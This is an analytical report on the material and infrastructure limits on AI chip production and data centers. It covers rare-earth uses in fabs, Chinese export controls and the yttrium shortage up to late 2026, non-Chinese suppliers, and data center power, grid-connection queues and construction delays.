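Hard drives are a significant use of rare-earth magnets, but accelerators don't need hard drives to calculate. AI servers usually keep their working data on solid-state drives, which have no magnets. Data centers still rely on hard drives for large archives because they cost much less per terabyte. At about 15 grams of magnets per drive, a site with 100,000 hard drives would contain 1.5 metric tons of magnets. If new hard drives became scarce, an operator could keep old ones longer, delete data or pay more for solid-state storage.

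Erbium is used in tiny amounts, but its function is important. Light signals weaken as they travel through fiber, and erbium amplifiers strengthen them without first converting them to electrical signals. Science News' *How rare earth elements’ hidden properties make modern technology possible* lists relaying signals through undersea cables among the uses of rare earths. Amplifiers are also used in links between distant data centers, though most links inside a building are too short to need them.

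An amplifier might use 10 meters of fiber whose core is 5 micrometers wide and contains 0.1 percent erbium by weight. The fiber would contain about 0.4 micrograms of erbium, so a million amplifiers would contain less than half a gram. Manufacturing losses would raise the amount needed, but a small stockpile could still last for years.

Yttrium is also important for gas turbines, which many developers of new data centers want for electricity. The gas inside a large turbine can be hotter than the melting point of the blades. Air flows through channels in the blades to cool them, and a ceramic coating slows the heat reaching the metal. The ceramic is usually zirconium oxide with about 7 or 8 percent yttrium oxide. Without a stabilizer such as yttrium, the zirconium oxide crystals would change structure and volume as the turbine heated and cooled, and the coating would crack. The U.S. Geological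 Survey (2025) lists jet engine coatings of the same kind among yttrium's uses.

Manufacturers need yttrium for every new gas turbine, and operators need more only when they repair or replace coated parts, which they have to do periodically. The generator that a gas turbine drives normally uses electromagnets, so it doesn't need neodymium. Some wind turbines do need neodymium, for the permanent magnets in their generators. Common direct-drive designs use around 600 kilograms of these magnets per megawatt.

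Fuel cells can supply data centers that are waiting for a grid connection. Some of these cells contain a ceramic that conducts oxygen ions better when made with scandium instead of yttrium. According to the U.S. Geological Survey's *Scandium* (2026), the world used only about 60 tons of scandium oxide in 2025, mostly for alloys and fuel cells. In such a small market, a large order from one fuel cell company could cause a shortage.

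### How much American chipmakers buy from China

More than 5 percent of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers originate in China, according to an October 2026 study that Ruberry covered for the news site Semafor. The study is probably one that the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the US chip industry's trade group, published that month. *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* (Liang and Wang, 2026) reports that the SIA compared where suppliers are based with where they make their products.

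American chipmakers spend about $27 billion a year on equipment and materials. They buy 95 percent of it from companies based in the United States, Europe or Japan, but only 68 percent of it is made there. Factories elsewhere therefore make about $8.6 billion of what they buy, although companies based elsewhere receive only about $1.4 billion. If Semafor's figure describes the same purchases, more than $1.35 billion worth originates in China.

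Neither figure measures dependence on rare earths. A Japanese factory might put a Chinese magnet into a robot and sell the robot to an American fab. If the study assigned the robot to its place of assembly, the whole purchase would count as Japanese. China's share by value could therefore be small even if many machines relied on Chinese magnets. The U.S. Geological Survey similarly notes that a significant amount of the rare earths entering the United States arrives inside finished goods.

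Ruberry also reports that China has about 90 percent of the rare earths needed for chipmaking. This figure matches China's share of processing. It can't refer to ore in the ground, because Akimitsu's concentration index for rare earth reserves is far too low for one country to hold 90 percent of them.

### Losing a material or losing a spare part

A fab that loses a material it consumes can keep running only while its stock lasts:

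time until production falls = stock ÷ weekly shortfall

Suppose a fab uses 100 drums of slurry a week and has 1,200 in storage that won't spoil (these numbers are invented). If deliveries stop, the fab runs out in 12 weeks and production stops unless it has qualified a substitute. If deliveries fall by half, the stock lasts 24 weeks, and then production falls by half. Rationing earlier would only spread the same loss over a longer time.

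If a fab can't get new magnets, its existing machines keep working until their motors fail. Technicians can use spare motors or take parts from idle machines. Production then declines gradually, although the loss of one critical machine could create a local bottleneck. EconoTimes notes that a shortage of specialized motor parts could make it harder to repair and expand production equipment.

A magnet shortage could reduce AI chip output much more by delaying new machines than by preventing repairs to existing ones. Suppose chipmakers plan to increase output by 30 percent in a year, entirely with new machines, but the shortage prevents anyone from finishing those machines. Failed motors also take 3 percent of existing production out of service. Output then falls to 97 percent of its original level instead of rising to 130 percent, a shortfall of 25 percent against the plan. If no motors had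 failed, the shortfall would still have been 23 percent.

A short delay to new machines might not hold up chip production if the fab's cleanroom was not ready for them. But equipment was already scarce in late 2026, so a missing magnet was more likely to delay production than in a year when machines were ready before the buildings.

Shortages of other materials that fabs consume may be more dangerous than shortages of rare earths. In a survey by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), part of the U.S. Commerce Department, semiconductor companies named 78 chemicals of concern, led by sulfuric acid and isopropyl alcohol. The United States imports much of its supply of the extremely pure forms of both that fabs need. The survey came before China's rare earth controls of April 2025, so companies might answer differently now.

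*No Gas, No Chips* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that specialty gases and chemicals are a $5 billion industry supporting $1 trillion of semiconductors. As with gallium, lost supply is a greater danger than higher prices. Losing an essential gas could shut down operating fabs sooner than a magnet shortage would.

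## Chinese export licenses and the search for other suppliers

Fabs use so little yttrium and dysprosium that the world's mines could easily supply them. But China separates most of what the mines produce, and since April 2025 exporters there have needed a government license to sell either metal abroad. In November 2026 yttrium oxide cost about $9 a kilogram in China and $1,150 in Europe, according to an article on the Chinese news site Guancha that draws on Bloomberg, Reuters and the Financial Times (王, 2026, *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*).

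### Why China separates most rare earths

China mines about 70 percent of the world's rare earths, does about 90 percent of the processing and makes 95 percent of the finished magnets. The consultancy CRU estimates that China has about 99 percent of the world's capacity to separate heavy rare earths, 王 reports.

A mine outside China doesn't always give buyers an alternative to Chinese suppliers, because its ore may be processed in China. Miners in Myanmar have long sent their heavy rare earths to China for processing. Until April 2025, MP Materials also sold much of the ore concentrate from Mountain Pass to China.

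Separation plants are difficult to copy because operators have to adjust hundreds of stages to the mix of elements in their ore. A small change in acidity at one stage alters what reaches the next, and it can take months before a new plant runs steadily. Chinese companies have decades of experience running these plants, and in December 2023 China banned exports of the technology.

The process also creates a lot of acidic, salty wastewater, and some ores leave radioactive thorium behind. For years many Chinese plants spent little on cleanup, which helped them undercut competitors. Chinese plants also have chemical suppliers and magnet makers nearby. A new plant elsewhere has to find customers for all the elements in its ore, or cover its costs from the few that sell well.

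### How an export license works

To sell a controlled material abroad, a Chinese exporter applies to the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and states who will use it and for what. Chinese regulations give MOFCOM 45 working days, or about nine weeks, to decide. A buyer with six weeks of stock could run out three weeks before receiving an answer, even if MOFCOM met the deadline.

Export license applications also give the Chinese government information about foreign industry. In 2025 Western companies complained that officials were asking for production details and customer lists. Officials can use such information to learn which companies have no other supplier, and therefore where refusing a license would do the most damage. This is an example of what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect.

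MOFCOM can refuse licenses to one company or country while granting them to others, without having to announce it. 王 cites a Reuters report from May 2026 about a large American company with both military and civilian businesses that was losing hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue a month because it could not get licenses. The White House eventually asked China to help.

王 writes that some Chinese suppliers hesitate to ship even with a license, because they fear the buyer might resell the material to a restricted user. China exported about 60 tons of yttrium oxide to the United States in March 2026 and none in May or June. Some shipments resumed in July, but far too few to meet demand.

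### The controls of 2025

China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths on April 4, 2025, two days after President Trump announced large tariffs on imports. The seven are samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The rules apply to exports to every country and also cover magnets that contain these elements.

Carmakers felt the effects within two months. Chinese magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford stopped production at a plant in Chicago for a week that month, and Suzuki suspended production of its Swift in Japan. No major chipmaker reported a similar stoppage. Exports recovered over the summer after talks between China and the United States.

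On October 9, 2025, China announced much broader controls. One announcement added holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium to the list of controlled elements. Others covered processing equipment and technology, lithium batteries and synthetic diamonds. Together the April and October controls covered every rare earth with a significant market except lanthanum, cerium, praseodymium and neodymium, according to Project Blue's *China's Ministry of Commerce announces enhanced export controls on rare earths*. The controls therefore left out the cerium that fabs use for polishing and neodymium magnets that contain no heavy rare earths.

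The most ambitious measure was MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), which extended the controls to goods made outside China. It covered certain magnets, parts containing those magnets, and sputtering targets, the pieces of metal that supply the atoms for thin films on a wafer. A foreign company would need a Chinese license to export one of these items if controlled rare earths from China made up at least 0.1 percent of the item's value. It would also need a license, whatever the percentage, if it had used Chinese rare earths and Chinese processing or magnet-making technology. *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items*, an analysis by the law firm Jones Day, compares these provisions with existing American rules on foreign-made goods.

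The 0.1 percent threshold is a share of the whole item's value, so it is less strict for expensive products than it sounds. Suppose a $2,000 motor contains 500 grams of magnets that are 3 percent dysprosium. At the 2025 price of $239 a kilogram, the dysprosium is worth about $3.60, or 0.18 percent of the motor's value, so the motor would need a license. An EUV machine costs about $340 million by Patel's figures. A ton of the same magnets would contain about $7,000 worth of dysprosium, or 0.002 percent of the machine's value. The rule would therefore have affected motors, spare parts and targets more than lithography machines, though a machine maker could still have been unable to finish its product without a part that needed a license.

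Notice 61 said that MOFCOM would in principle refuse exports to foreign military users and to companies on its control lists, including subsidiaries in which those companies held at least 50 percent. It would review other applications case by case if they involved:

- logic chips at 14 nanometers or below
- memory chips with 256 or more layers
- equipment or materials for making these chips
- AI research with potential military uses

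All the leading AI accelerators use logic well below 14 nanometers, so suppliers to the fabs that make them would have needed individual approval. The memory rule appears to refer to flash storage, which manufacturers build in hundreds of layers, rather than HBM, which typically has between 8 and 16 dies in a stack. MOFCOM had given itself wide discretion over exports for advanced chips without banning them.

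Most of these rules never took effect. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October, and on November 7 MOFCOM's *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025) suspended the October controls until November 10, 2026. The license requirement for the five additional elements had been due to start on November 8, according to an analysis by Geopolitechs, and the rules on foreign-made goods on December 1.

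### The rules in December 2026

On November 9, 2026, one day before the suspension was due to end, China extended it to January 10, 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the extension as part of wider negotiations over a lasting trade deal. Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen later in November.

Gallium and germanium have a separate deadline. China banned their export to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban in November 2025. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports that the suspension was due to end on November 27, 2026, but China extended it to January 27, 2027. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) says that China announced the extension after the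 Trump–Xi summit and that the two leaders planned to meet again at the G20.

| Chinese control | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licenses for gallium and germanium, to all countries | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| April 2025 | Licenses for seven rare earths, to all countries | In force |
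| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, processing technology and some foreign-made goods | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| January and February 2026 | Bans on dual-use exports to Japanese military users and 20 listed Japanese organizations | In force |

Reports that China has suspended its rare earth controls can therefore be misleading. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that exporters of dysprosium, terbium and the other five elements on the April 2025 list must still get licenses case by case. These license rules led to the yttrium shortage.

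China could also restore the suspended rules quickly. The law firm Pillsbury, in *China Suspends Export Controls on Certain Critical Minerals and Related Items*, advised companies in 2025 to keep tracing Chinese materials in their supply chains because the legal framework was still in place. Manufacturers can stockpile materials during a two-month extension, but a refinery takes longer than that to build.

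### Japan in 2010

China had restricted rare earth exports long before these controls. In September 2010 the Japanese coast guard detained a Chinese fishing captain after a collision near islands that both countries claim. Traders soon reported that Chinese customs officers were holding back rare earths bound for Japan, which bought most of its supply from China. The Chinese government denied that there was an embargo, and shipments returned to normal after about two months. Japanese import records do not show a complete halt, and researchers still disagree about whether China ordered one.

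Prices rose sharply, but the dispute was only part of the reason. Before the collision, China had cut its worldwide export quota for 2010 by about 40 percent, to roughly 30,000 tons. Neodymium oxide cost an average of about $50 a kilogram outside China in 2010 and more than $300 in the third quarter of 2011. Dysprosium oxide rose from about $230 to more than $2,000. By 2013 both prices had fallen most of the way back.

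No major chipmaker reported stopping production. Cerium, which companies use to polish glass and chips, also became many times more expensive, and some manufacturers responded by using less of it and recycling their slurry. The episode shows that industry can adapt to a short interruption, but two months was not long enough to exhaust many companies' stocks.

### Gallium and germanium from 2023

China's controls on gallium and germanium have lasted much longer. Exports almost stopped in August and September 2023 while companies waited for their first licenses, then partly recovered. China shipped neither metal to the United States in the first ten months of 2024, even before it announced the ban that December.

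European prices for both metals roughly doubled between mid-2023 and the end of 2024. American companies turned to other sellers, including some in Belgium, which refines germanium. The U.S. Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on exports of both metals could reduce U.S. GDP by $3.4 billion, far less than the $600 billion it estimated for a 30 percent loss of neodymium.

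No major chipmaker reported a production stoppage here either. But this is weak evidence about AI accelerators, because their logic dies and memory are made of silicon, not gallium compounds. A severe shortage could affect the lasers in a data center's optical links, or some of its power supplies, before it affected the accelerators.

The shortage continued after China suspended its ban on exports to the United States. In November 2026, a year after the suspension, gallium still cost 12 times as much abroad as in China, according to the Bloomberg figures that 王 cites. China's 2023 licensing rules still applied, and they can keep supplies tight without a ban. Bauxite refineries outside China could add equipment to recover gallium. The Greek company Metlen, for example, plans to produce 50 tons a year by 2028.

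### The yttrium shortage

The most relevant case for chipmaking began in November 2025, when Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, made remarks about Taiwan that angered China. In June 2026, the Thai news agency InfoQuest reported Chinese customs data showing no exports of dysprosium or terbium to Japan since November and only small amounts of yttrium since December.

The official restrictions are narrower than these figures suggest. According to EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026), China banned exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to Japanese military users on January 6, 2026. On February 24 it extended the ban to 20 Japanese organizations and placed another 20 under closer review. Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026) reports that the Chinese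 foreign ministry says the aim is to prevent Japan's "remilitarization." Civilian companies can still apply for licenses, but very little yttrium reaches them.

In the first nine months of 2026, China exported 18 tons of yttrium oxide to Japan, compared with 887 tons in the same period of 2025. Japan bought more from South Korea, the United States and other countries, but its total imports still fell by about 70 percent, to 294 tons. Imports from outside China therefore roughly tripled, from around 90 tons to 276. Some of this yttrium may originally have come from China. Ramón Barúa, the chief executive of the rare earth company Aclara, told Bloomberg that the supplies trading outside China were probably stocks that buyers had built up before the controls.

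Yttrium also became expensive in places not involved in the dispute with Japan. On November 17, high-purity yttrium oxide cost about $1,650 a kilogram in North America, according to ChinaTechNews' *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026). The element itself is not scarce. The U.S. Geological Survey estimates that the rare earths mined in 2025 contained the equivalent of 10,000 to 15,000 tons of yttrium oxide, about ten times what Japan normally imports in a year.

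In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Japanese officials and trading companies feared shortages within months, which could disrupt chip, car and defense production. Japan's industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, denied the report. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right because Japan keeps the size of its reserves secret.

Some companies had already been affected. In February two North American coating companies told Reuters they had paused part of their production. One was saving its remaining yttrium for engine makers and other large customers, and had stopped taking orders from small or foreign ones. In August the head of Mitsui Kinzoku, a Japanese company that makes coating materials for chip equipment, said the company had no yttrium to spare for customers in China. But the Japanese memory maker Kioxia said in November that its production was unaffected for the time being.

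The shortage has interrupted some suppliers, but no chipmaker has reported losing production because of it, and Nvidia says that memory and other chip components are limiting its sales now. *Japan is Just “Months” Away From Running Out of a Critical Rare Earth Mineral* (Bleeker, 2026) uses the shortage to argue that rare earths are becoming AI's biggest bottleneck, but the evidence so far does not support this.

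Fabs can also pay more than most other buyers. The fab in the earlier example, with 1,000 etching chambers, had about 750 kilograms of yttrium oxide in its coatings. At $1,150 a kilogram, this would cost about $860,000, a minor expense for a plant that costs billions of dollars. If 100 such fabs recoated every chamber once a year, and the coating process wasted two-thirds of the powder, they would need 225 tons a year. Japan alone imported more than that in the first nine months of 2026, despite the shortage.

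Fabs are still at risk because they need very pure yttrium in a form their equipment makers have approved. They also buy coated parts rather than raw oxide, so a fab may not know that a supplier several steps up the supply chain is running out. Kioxia's statement may partly reflect stocks at those suppliers, which new shipments would eventually have to replace.

The wider damage in Japan shows that stocks can run down while large manufacturers still appear unaffected. The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026) reports that disrupted supplies of tungsten and of rare earths for magnets affected car manufacturing. By July, corporate filings showed the shortages starting to affect the broader economy (Sugiyama and Suzuki, *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed*, 2026).

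### Other suppliers

Companies outside China already produce significant amounts of light rare earths. They produce far less dysprosium and terbium, and almost no separated yttrium.

| Material | Supplier | Output or plan |
|---|---|---|
| Neodymium-praseodymium oxide (light) | Lynas, Malaysia | About 6,600 tons in the year to June 2025 |
| Neodymium-praseodymium oxide (light) | MP Materials, California | About 1,900 tons in the first nine months of 2025 |
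| Dysprosium and terbium (heavy) | Lynas, Malaysia | Production began in mid-2025 |
| Dysprosium and terbium (heavy) | MP Materials, California | Plant designed for about 200 tons a year, with a planned start in 2026 |
| Yttrium (heavy) | USA Rare Earth, Colorado | First samples to customers in November 2026 |
| Yttrium (heavy) | Lynas, Malaysia | Production planned by 2028 |
| Mixed rare earths containing yttrium | Viridis, Brazil, for Solvay in France | First shipments expected in 2028 |

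At those rates, Lynas and MP Materials together produce enough neodymium and praseodymium for about 25,000 tons of magnets a year. By a generous estimate, the EUV machines ASML makes in a year contain only 65 tons of magnets, so chip equipment could in principle use magnets made entirely from non-Chinese light rare earths.

Turning the oxides into metal and then magnets is harder. In July 2026 the American company Evolution Metals received its first neodymium-praseodymium metal from Vietnam, according to Argus Media's *Evolution gets first Vietnam NdPr metal shipment* (2026). The five-ton shipment was enough for fewer than 20 tons of magnets. The German magnet maker VAC had planned for its new South Carolina plant to have a capacity of 2,000 tons a year by early 2026, according to SMM's *China's Rare Earth Export Controls Temporarily Suspended for One Year*. Evelyn's *Energy Fuels acquires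 German magnet maker VAC for $1.9 bln* (2026) reports that the American mining company Energy Fuels agreed in June to buy VAC for $1.9 billion. The deal would bring mining, separation and magnet making under one owner.

Supplies of heavy rare earths from outside China are taking longer to develop. The Japanese trading company Sojitz began working with Lynas in 2011 to reduce Japan's reliance on China, but it received its first dysprosium and terbium from Lynas's Malaysian plant only in October 2025. A year later, dysprosium still cost about 20 times as much abroad as in China, and terbium about 8 times as much. Sojitz does not expect the supply of heavy rare earths from Malaysia, including yttrium, to increase before the second half of 2027.

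USA Rare Earth has moved faster with yttrium, but its Colorado plant is a demonstration project. Customers will use the first batches for initial tests, and the company still has to adjust its process and complete qualification. Its mine in Brazil began commercial shipments in November 2026, but it ships a mixture of rare earths, so another plant still has to separate out the yttrium.

### Stockpiles, recycling and other motors

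Until new plants open, buyers must rely largely on stocks. Japan's policy has been to hold about 60 days' supply of most rare metals and up to 180 days of the riskiest ones. If imports fall by 70 percent, a stock equal to six months of normal use lasts 6 ÷ 0.7, or about 8.6 months. Private stocks would extend that period, so a warning in October, about ten months after most yttrium shipments stopped, is plausible.

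If Japan's yttrium imports stayed 70 percent below normal while it waited for Lynas's supply, from December 2025 to January 2028, the shortfall over those 25 months would equal about 17 months of normal use. The government could still protect chipmaking by giving it priority, since fabs need only a small share of the yttrium Japan uses, but other industries would then face deeper cuts.

Recycling will not help much in the next year or two. The trade publication Skillings says it takes three to five years to expand a pilot recycling plant to industrial scale, but gives no source. Magnets can stay in use for decades, which limits the supply of scrap. Yttrium from etching chambers is even harder to recover, because pumps carry off much of what wears away.

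Motors without rare-earth magnets are already common in industry, and BMW and Renault use them in some electric cars. Wider use of these motors would leave more neodymium for equipment that has no good substitute, but it would not ease the yttrium shortage.

### Whether withholding exports creates rivals

Export restrictions raise prices abroad, which encourages new producers and gives buyers a reason to use less. According to one view, China therefore weakens its position each time it withholds supplies. Some events after 2010 support this view. China's share of rare earth mining fell from about 97 percent to about 70 percent, and in 2016 Honda announced a hybrid car motor with no heavy rare earths in its magnets.

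But China kept its lead in separation, and low prices after the 2010 crisis drove out some of its new competitors. The American company Molycorp spent more than $1 billion on reviving the Mountain Pass mine and went bankrupt in 2015, after prices collapsed. Lynas, the main rival to emerge from the crisis, survived partly because it had support from the Japanese government, which cared about more than the current price. Sojitz and a Japanese government agency had lent it $250 million.

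Yttrium poses an even greater risk to investors. Suppose a new plant makes 100 tons of yttrium oxide a year at a cost of $50 a kilogram (these numbers are invented). At a price of $1,150 a kilogram, the plant earns a profit of $110 million a year. If China allows normal exports and the price falls to $9, the plant loses $4.1 million a year. An investor has to decide now whether to build a plant that may not open until 2028, and the Chinese government controls how long the high price lasts.

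Governments can reduce this risk by guaranteeing a minimum price. The U.S. Department of Defense has given MP Materials a ten-year guarantee of $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium. If the market price is $80, the government pays the other $30. ChinaTechNews reports that MP received $8.1 million in such payments in the third quarter of 2026.

Yttrium producers generally lack guaranteed minimum prices. In November 2026 USA Rare Earth announced a 15-year sales contract for its Brazilian project with a buyer backed by the American government. It sets minimum prices for neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium, but not for yttrium, even though yttrium's price had risen the most. 王 explains that the first four have steady long-term demand from magnet makers, while the high price of yttrium comes mostly from the lack of Chinese exports. Analysts at the investment firm Sprott also expect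 the yttrium price gap to narrow, but think a smaller premium could still make some Western projects profitable.

The restrictions could even increase China's share of later production steps. According to 王, companies can export some finished products, including certain yttrium coating powders, without the license that raw yttrium oxide requires. A foreign company could buy the powder from China instead of making it from Chinese oxide. Mitsui Kinzoku had planned to buy yttrium in China, turn it into coating material in Japan and sell that back to Chinese equipment makers. If it can't get the yttrium, Chinese coating companies, some of which are already qualifying their own materials, could take over those customers. Once customers have approved a Chinese supplier, they may not switch back when raw yttrium becomes available again.

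The argument that withholding exports creates rivals is therefore strongest over a decade and for light rare earths, where foreign production is already substantial, and weaker for yttrium over the next two years. Clayton and colleagues' work suggests that China would lose much of its leverage if other suppliers held even 10 percent of the market, but in late 2026 plants outside China did only about 1 percent of heavy rare earth separation. Chipmakers need much less than 10 percent, so a small plant with government support could protect them well before other industries. Its output would still need to pass their purity tests, and the first American samples reached customers only in November.

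## Data center space and electricity

Even if chipmakers get every material and machine they need, an accelerator is useless until it is in a building with power and cooling. Preparing the building involves a landowner, a local government, an electric utility and many equipment makers, and any of them can delay the others.

### What has to be ready

Most of the lead times below come from the SemiAnalysis article *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). The construction time comes from Sightline Climate (2026), a firm that tracks energy projects, and the turbine dates come from Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The fit-out time is an assumption from Epoch AI's timelines.

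| What a data center needs | Lead time in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Site and permits | Varies by place; one air permit review in New Mexico was due to last eight months |
| Grid connection | Seven to ten years in several American metropolitan areas |
| Gas turbines, if it makes its own power | About three to five years |
| Large transformers and other main electrical equipment | Three to four years from several big manufacturers |
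| Most other critical electrical and cooling equipment | More than a year |
| Construction | 12 to 18 months |
| Fitting out after the roof is finished | About five months |

A developer can work on most of these at once, so the slowest one largely determines when the data center opens. In a crowded area, the slowest is the grid connection. S&P Global reports waits of six years or more in key American markets.

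Where power is available, the longest wait may be for transformers, which lower the grid's voltage to a level the building can use. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* puts that wait at four or five years, compared with two to two and a half years before the AI boom. One missing part can delay a whole transformer, and Knuhtsen and colleagues report quoted waits of three to five years for the bushings of a device that adjusts the voltage.

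Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centers in two years or less, counting from the start of land clearing or construction. That count can leave out the waits described above, because the owner may already have spent years arranging power. Big cloud companies buy land in several places in advance and order transformers long before the walls go up. Knuhtsen and colleagues say the whole process can take more than four years for a newcomer with no site.

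Newcomers also tend to underestimate how long construction takes. In March 2025 the developer DataOne planned to take four months to deliver the first 50 megawatts of a New Jersey data center for the cloud company Nebius. The building went up quickly, but some suppliers delivered late, and workers were still installing chillers for the second 25 megawatts in mid-December. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the full 50 megawatts took 10 or 11 months, which is still fast for the industry.

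A shortage of skilled labor can slow every stage of a data center project. Construction executives told the Financial Times that sites lacked electricians and pipe fitters, according to Tom's Hardware. Developers have responded by raising wages, housing workers on site and ordering prefabricated sections that need less assembly.

### The largest data centers

Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, was the largest AI data center by power in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceX's Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824. These figures cover only the computing hardware. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

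Epoch AI finds the sites through company announcements, permits and satellite images. If it knows which chips a site has, it multiplies the number of chips by the server power per chip. Otherwise it uses a less reliable method, estimating the power from the cooling equipment visible in the images. About 80 percent of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle probably has between 740 and 1,450 megawatts.

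New Carlisle's lead of 10 percent is therefore well within the margin of error, and it depends on the measure used. Epoch AI still ranked Colossus 2 first by computing capacity in November. Colossus 2 may also need more power in total, because Epoch AI normally adds 20 percent for cooling and other overhead at Amazon's sites and 40 percent at smaller operators' sites. With those additions, New Carlisle would need 1,244 megawatts and Colossus 2 would need 1,324.

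The trend is more reliable than the ranking. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. In yearly terms:

power: 2^(12/10) = 2.3 times a year

computing capacity: 2^(12/7) = 3.3 times a year

capacity per watt: 3.3 ÷ 2.3 = 1.43 times a year

The last figure agrees well with Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year. Better chips explain part of the growth of the largest sites, but most of it has come from using more electricity.

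The projects now under way may not keep up this pace. If the power record doubled every ten months from New Carlisle's 1,037 megawatts, it would reach about 3,600 megawatts by May 2028. The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have about 2,263 megawatts by then. Epoch AI lists a planned site only after construction starts, so a new project could still reach that level, but it would have to start soon.

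### How much power AI needs in total

Running all the AI chips that the main manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, Epoch AI estimates. The calculation is:

total power = 2.5 × (chips of each type × rated power of that type, added up)

The chips themselves account for 12 gigawatts. A multiplier of about 2.5, taken from a data center that uses Nvidia's GB200, accounts for the rest of the servers, networking, cooling and losses in distributing power. A chip rated at 1,000 watts therefore needs about 2,500 watts of capacity at the site.

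Epoch AI has also described the 30 gigawatts as the capacity of the world's AI data centers, but the figure is calculated from chips sold, including any still in storage. It can't be used to determine whether companies had enough power to run the chips.

Arshad (2026) reports in *A ‘mismatch in timing’* that American data centers' demand for power is growing 19 percent a year while the grid grows by 2 percent. These percentages apply to very different totals, which makes the contrast less alarming. Data centers used about 180 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to the estimates compared in *AI data center energy in 2026* (Mytton, 2026). That is a little over 4 percent of American electricity, so a year of 19 percent growth adds less than 1 percent to the national total.

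The shortages are regional because data centers can be built faster than the power plants and power lines needed to serve them, as TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* points out.

### The grid connection queues

Before connecting a new power plant or a very large customer, a grid operator simulates how the connection would change the flow of electricity at peak demand. If it would overload a line or substation, the utility has to estimate the cost of an upgrade and then build it. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) explains that operators have traditionally taken requests in order of arrival and charged very little for them. Developers therefore file speculative requests, or ask to connect the same project in several places. When a developer withdraws a request, the operator may have to repeat the studies for projects behind it in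 the queue. One repeat study raised a wind project's upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million when the project was already running.

Power plants and large customers wait in separate queues to connect to the grid, and news reports sometimes confuse the two. At the end of 2025, power plants and storage projects totaling 2,061 gigawatts were waiting to connect to American grids, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study. S&P Global (2026) counted 1,740 gigawatts in June 2026. Most of these projects will never be built. Of the capacity that developers requested from 2000 to 2020, 13 percent was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75 percent.

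This queue affects data centers indirectly, by delaying the power plants that would supply them. The wait is slowly getting shorter. Plants that began operating in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026).

The queue of large customers is growing much faster. In October 2025, ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, had requests for 143.5 gigawatts from data centers. By April 2026 it was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts from large customers, over 87 percent of it for data centers. The state's record demand is about 85 gigawatts. Knuhtsen and colleagues dismiss 311 gigawatts of the data center requests as "phantom" demand. That would leave about 46 gigawatts of serious projects, which is still more than half of that record.

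Texas now requires applicants to show that they control a site and to pay at least $100,000 for a study. Speculative requests have started to slow as a result.

### How many projects are late

In March 2026 Sightline Climate predicted that 30 to 50 percent of the data center capacity due worldwide that year would not be ready by the end of the year. It tracks projects above 50 megawatts and compares their announced dates with their progress on permits, grid connections and construction. About 16 gigawatts was due in 2026, but only 5 gigawatts was under construction. The other 11 gigawatts had only been announced, and construction typically takes at least a year. Latitude Media (2026) reports that a quarter of the 140 projects had not disclosed how they would get power.

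Knuhtsen and colleagues reject a claim that spread after Bloomberg used Sightline Climate's data, that half of the year's American data center capacity is late or canceled. They say two cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. They also argue that a serious forecast would never have included most of the 11 gigawatts, because new developers often announce dates before they have financing or equipment. Over six months, their own forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1 percent for sites that big cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5 percent for sites they lease.

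However, SemiAnalysis's forecast could stay the same even while companies missed the dates they had promised, because it already allowed for many delays. SemiAnalysis also sells its data to investors and competes with firms like Sightline Climate.

A third estimate, by the satellite company SynMax, was that about 40 percent of American sites due in 2026 were likely to be more than three months late. SynMax looks for milestones such as cleared land and foundations, then checks them against permits, company statements and interviews. In early April, it saw signs of construction on only one of the ten buildings Oracle is putting up for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas. Oracle and OpenAI said the work was on schedule, but Epoch AI also expects a delay, with the first capacity there coming in January 2027 instead of late 2026 as announced.

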